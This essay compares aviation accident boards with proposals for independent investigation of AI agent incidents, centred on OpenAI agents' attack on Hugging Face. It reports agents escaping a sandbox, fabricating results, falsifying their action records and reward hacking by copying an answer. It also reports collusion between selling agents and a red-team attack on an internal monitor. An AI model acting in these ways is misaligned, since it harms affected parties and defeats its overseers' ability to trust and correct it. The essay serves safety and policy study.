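Fishers at Alanya can see who is at fault. After a plane crash, though, the cause may be unknown at first, and the people who could explain it may fear losing their jobs or going to prison.

Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation gives accident investigations a single purpose, preventing accidents: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Police and courts can still pursue the people responsible, but in separate inquiries. In the United States, nobody may use the accident board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A mechanic who admits misreading a manual therefore gives the board a reason to improve it, and lawyers in such a lawsuit can't use the board's report as evidence against the mechanic.

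The separation also improves explanations. A board can find that a worn part, an unclear manual and a tired crew all contributed. It doesn't have to choose the earliest decisive error, as benchmarks for attributing failed runs to agents usually require.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena documents and testimony. It lets manufacturers and airlines contribute engineers, since few others know the aircraft as well. But it directs the engineers' work, excludes the companies' lawyers and writes the analysis itself.

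Confidential reporting also helps institutions learn from accidents that almost happened. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's. In 1976, the US aviation regulator set up a reporting system that NASA runs. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Because people choose what to report, the reports can help identify hazards but can't show how common they are.

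Flying has become much safer since boards began investigating accidents, though better engines, radar and training also contributed. The clearest objection to the NTSB is that it can only recommend changes. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in July 1996 and killed 230 people, the board called that December for measures to make the vapour in such tanks less flammable. The regulator did not issue a rule on this until July 2008.

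### METR's call for investigations, beside the accident board

METR published a proposal on 28 July 2026 for how outside researchers could investigate agents' behaviour after an incident, according to its *Updates*. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from large developers acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a sandbox or fabricating results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such cases systematically and to have independent researchers lead the investigation of the worst ones, or at least review it in depth.

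Investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for what caused the behaviour, including whether particular training runs reinforced it, and assess whether the company's planned repairs would remove it.

Transcripts alone can't answer these questions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a program on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and still ran to the right. Records of the original levels couldn't have shown whether the program had learned to "get the coin" or "go right". METR therefore wants investigators to be able to run the models in similar situations,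 search the training data and, ideally, retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

| | NTSB | What METR proposes | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to investigate | Law, with subpoenas | Cooperation from the company | An invitation from OpenAI |
| Who leads | The board's own staff | Independent researchers, or company staff whose work they review | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research |
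| Evidence | Wreckage, flight recorders, maintenance files, witnesses | Complete transcripts or environments, staff interviews, training data | An archive of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts |
| Reproducing the failure | Tests of parts, and simulators | Running every model involved | No access to the research model behind most of the activity |
| Causes | The main purpose | A main purpose, including causes in training | Outside the agreed scope |

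METR has expertise that an aviation board lacks, since testing what agents do is its ordinary work. But it is less independent, because a company that dislikes one report can choose not to invite it back. Wijk and colleagues had future invitations in mind when they drafted their report.

Critics in Congress concentrated on these terms. Citing the New York Times, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit". CyberScoop quotes Senator Hawley's complaint that the auditors had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it. In a letter from his office, Representative Casar objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" is no substitute for releasing the evidence to the public. He gives the period they could examine as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical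 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. The investigators write that they focused mostly on the shorter period.

Others want the government to investigate. In a letter described by MacKenzie in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, a coalition of policy, safety and research leaders asked for an independent inquiry. Common Dreams quotes Arnold and Llerena, who propose a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR. A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes a similar comparison with Boeing, which does not decide alone whether a plane with a structural fault may fly.

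A subpoena would give investigators access, but they would still need money and staff. Wijk and colleagues estimated that their analysis used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models at list prices, which OpenAI provided free. A public body would need its own budget for this, and would have to hire researchers who could otherwise work for the companies. Voluntary access has also continued. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found new vulnerabilities. But a company with something to hide is the least likely to invite investigators in, and only a legal power can force it to give them access.

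Separating causes from blame would protect a company's staff more than its agents. The OpenAI employees who saw the message board in May, or let the run continue on 27 June, know things that aren't in any transcript, and they have careers to protect. A confidential channel between companies could also let one warn a competitor about a weakness before the competitor's agents find it, which United couldn't do in 1974.

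Records of agents' actions need more protection than an aircraft's flight recorder, because agents can tamper with them. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions. In October METR argued that companies should guard the tools that record agents' behaviour as closely as they guard critical security systems.

### What changes when the members are agents

Each of these mechanisms relies on something about people that may not be true of language models. The table shows how each difference affects correction, and whether researchers have measured the effect or only argued for it.

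| Difference | Effect on correction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Harder where a person must decide, easier where software can halt the agents | Agents' speed measured, effect argued |
| Independence of judgement | Harder to notice an error, easier to repair it in every copy | Shared errors measured, ease of repair argued |
| Whether penalties matter | Harder, unless the penalty affects what the agent pursues | Measured in simulated markets, argued elsewhere |
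| Memory | Easier with complete logs, harder once false notes spread | Both observed in incidents, overall effect argued |
| Willingness to dissent | Harder | Measured in one incident and in experiments, without a matched human group |
| Replacing or resetting members | Easier, unless the model itself is at fault | Observed in incidents |
| Legitimacy | Easier inside one organisation, harder between several | Argued |

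Hugging Face's analysis of the attack found about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, nearly five a minute. Reviewing them at one a minute would take a person more than seven working weeks. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and elections are years apart. Investigations and elections can lead to changes in the rules or the model before the next incident, but they are too slow to help during one. The operator then has to rely on automatic halts like those in the futures market.

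A free press is useful because reporters see things that ministers don't, and Alanya's rotation works because a fisher who loses a site has a reason to complain. Copies of one model have the same training and often the same instructions, so a thousand of them may add little to the judgement of one. Kim and colleagues found that even different models share many of their errors. But copies are easier to correct than a thousand officials with the same prejudice, who would each have to be persuaded. Just as engineers who find a fault in one aircraft know where to look in others of the same type, an operator who finds the cause of a failure in one agent can change every copy. Investigators can also rerun an agent many times, which an accident board can't do with a crash. Accident investigation therefore seems to carry over better than elections or a press made up of agents.

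Penalties are harder to transfer. In laboratory games, people more than tripled their earnings when all they could do was talk to each other, while a written prohibition barely reduced collusion between selling agents. The games differed too much for a direct comparison, but people have reasons to keep a promise that an agent may lack, such as shame, friendship and the prospect of meeting again. For an agent, the closest thing to a lasting penalty is the training signal that changes its weights, and at OpenAI that signal sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and was rewarded for success. A fine during later use would have to overcome what the agent learned from such training.

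Reid and colleagues advise keeping a monitor's scores out of training, which serves a similar purpose to keeping a board's report out of court. Pilots stop reporting their mistakes if every report is punished, and agents may likewise learn to hide theirs if they are trained on those scores.

A log keeps an agent's actions and often the reasoning text that preceded them, whereas witnesses to a plane crash forget and disagree. But a lasting record is a problem when it is false and other agents read it, as in AI Village. Fishers remember for years who cheated them, but an agent that starts each run afresh doesn't know which of its peers misled the group last week. Penalties that rise with repeated offences therefore need a platform that keeps each agent's history.

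People aren't reliable dissenters either. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, 26 of 40 participants followed an experimenter's orders to give what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum. When two apparent fellow participants refused to go on, only 4 of 40 continued to the maximum. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recorded doubts only in their private reasoning, where no other agent could read them. Visible disagreement would probably help agents too, since agents in Hu's experiments kept right answers more often when the panel against them was not unanimous. But the operator would have to build a channel for raising objections and make someone outside the group responsible for answering them.

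Popper's problem of how to remove a ruler without bloodshed hardly arises for an operator that controls the computers, since it can end an agent's run in seconds. But removing an agent may change little if the operator replaces it with another copy of the same model that reads the same files. Popper made a similar complaint about proportional representation, under which a leader whom the voters had rejected could return to office with a new coalition partner.

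Legitimacy matters for human institutions because people who don't accept a decision may resist it or, as happened with Ethereum, leave. An operator can halt its agents without their consent. Letting the agents vote would also settle little, since a one-line note could change their votes greatly in the simulated fishery. But the people whom the agents affect have a claim to be heard. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and the two companies had accepted no common authority that could have ordered a halt. When several organisations share an environment, correction therefore depends on agreements between people, which politics can delay as much as any other agreement.

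### Why resemblance to a human institution is no proof of safety

Human mechanisms for correcting errors often work late or not at all. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, largely because the accounting software Horizon showed money missing that had never existed. Courts usually presumed that a computer was working properly unless the accused could show otherwise, and the accused could not see its records. Britain had free elections, independent courts and a press that reported the problem, starting with the magazine Computer Weekly in 2009. Yet the High Court did not rule that the software had serious faults until 2019, and Parliament did not overturn most of the convictions until 2024, a few months after a television drama had made the victims famous.

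Accident boards have also failed to prevent repeat accidents. In November 2018, a month after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, investigators published a preliminary report showing that an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Airlines kept flying the model, and regulators around the world grounded it only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157 people. The investigators had found the danger before the second crash but had no power to stop the flights.

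Scholars may also have described unusually successful institutions, since communities that ruined their fisheries generally left fewer rules behind to study. The successful institutions may depend on habits and loyalties that nobody wrote down, and an operator who copies the written rules can't assume that those habits and loyalties will follow. Vedanta and Kumaraguru simulated governments with courts, parliaments and independent agencies, and many of the runs still ended in corruption.

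The human record is still useful because it shows what a correction needs, such as someone who notices the error, someone with the power to act and a reason for that person to do so. Horizon's victims noticed the errors but could not correct them, and the Post Office, which could, did not want to. An operator can test whether a particular group of agents has what it needs. The operator can plant a false figure in the shared files of two otherwise identical groups, give only one of them an agent that acts as a court, and measure how long each group takes to remove the figure and repair the work that relied on it.
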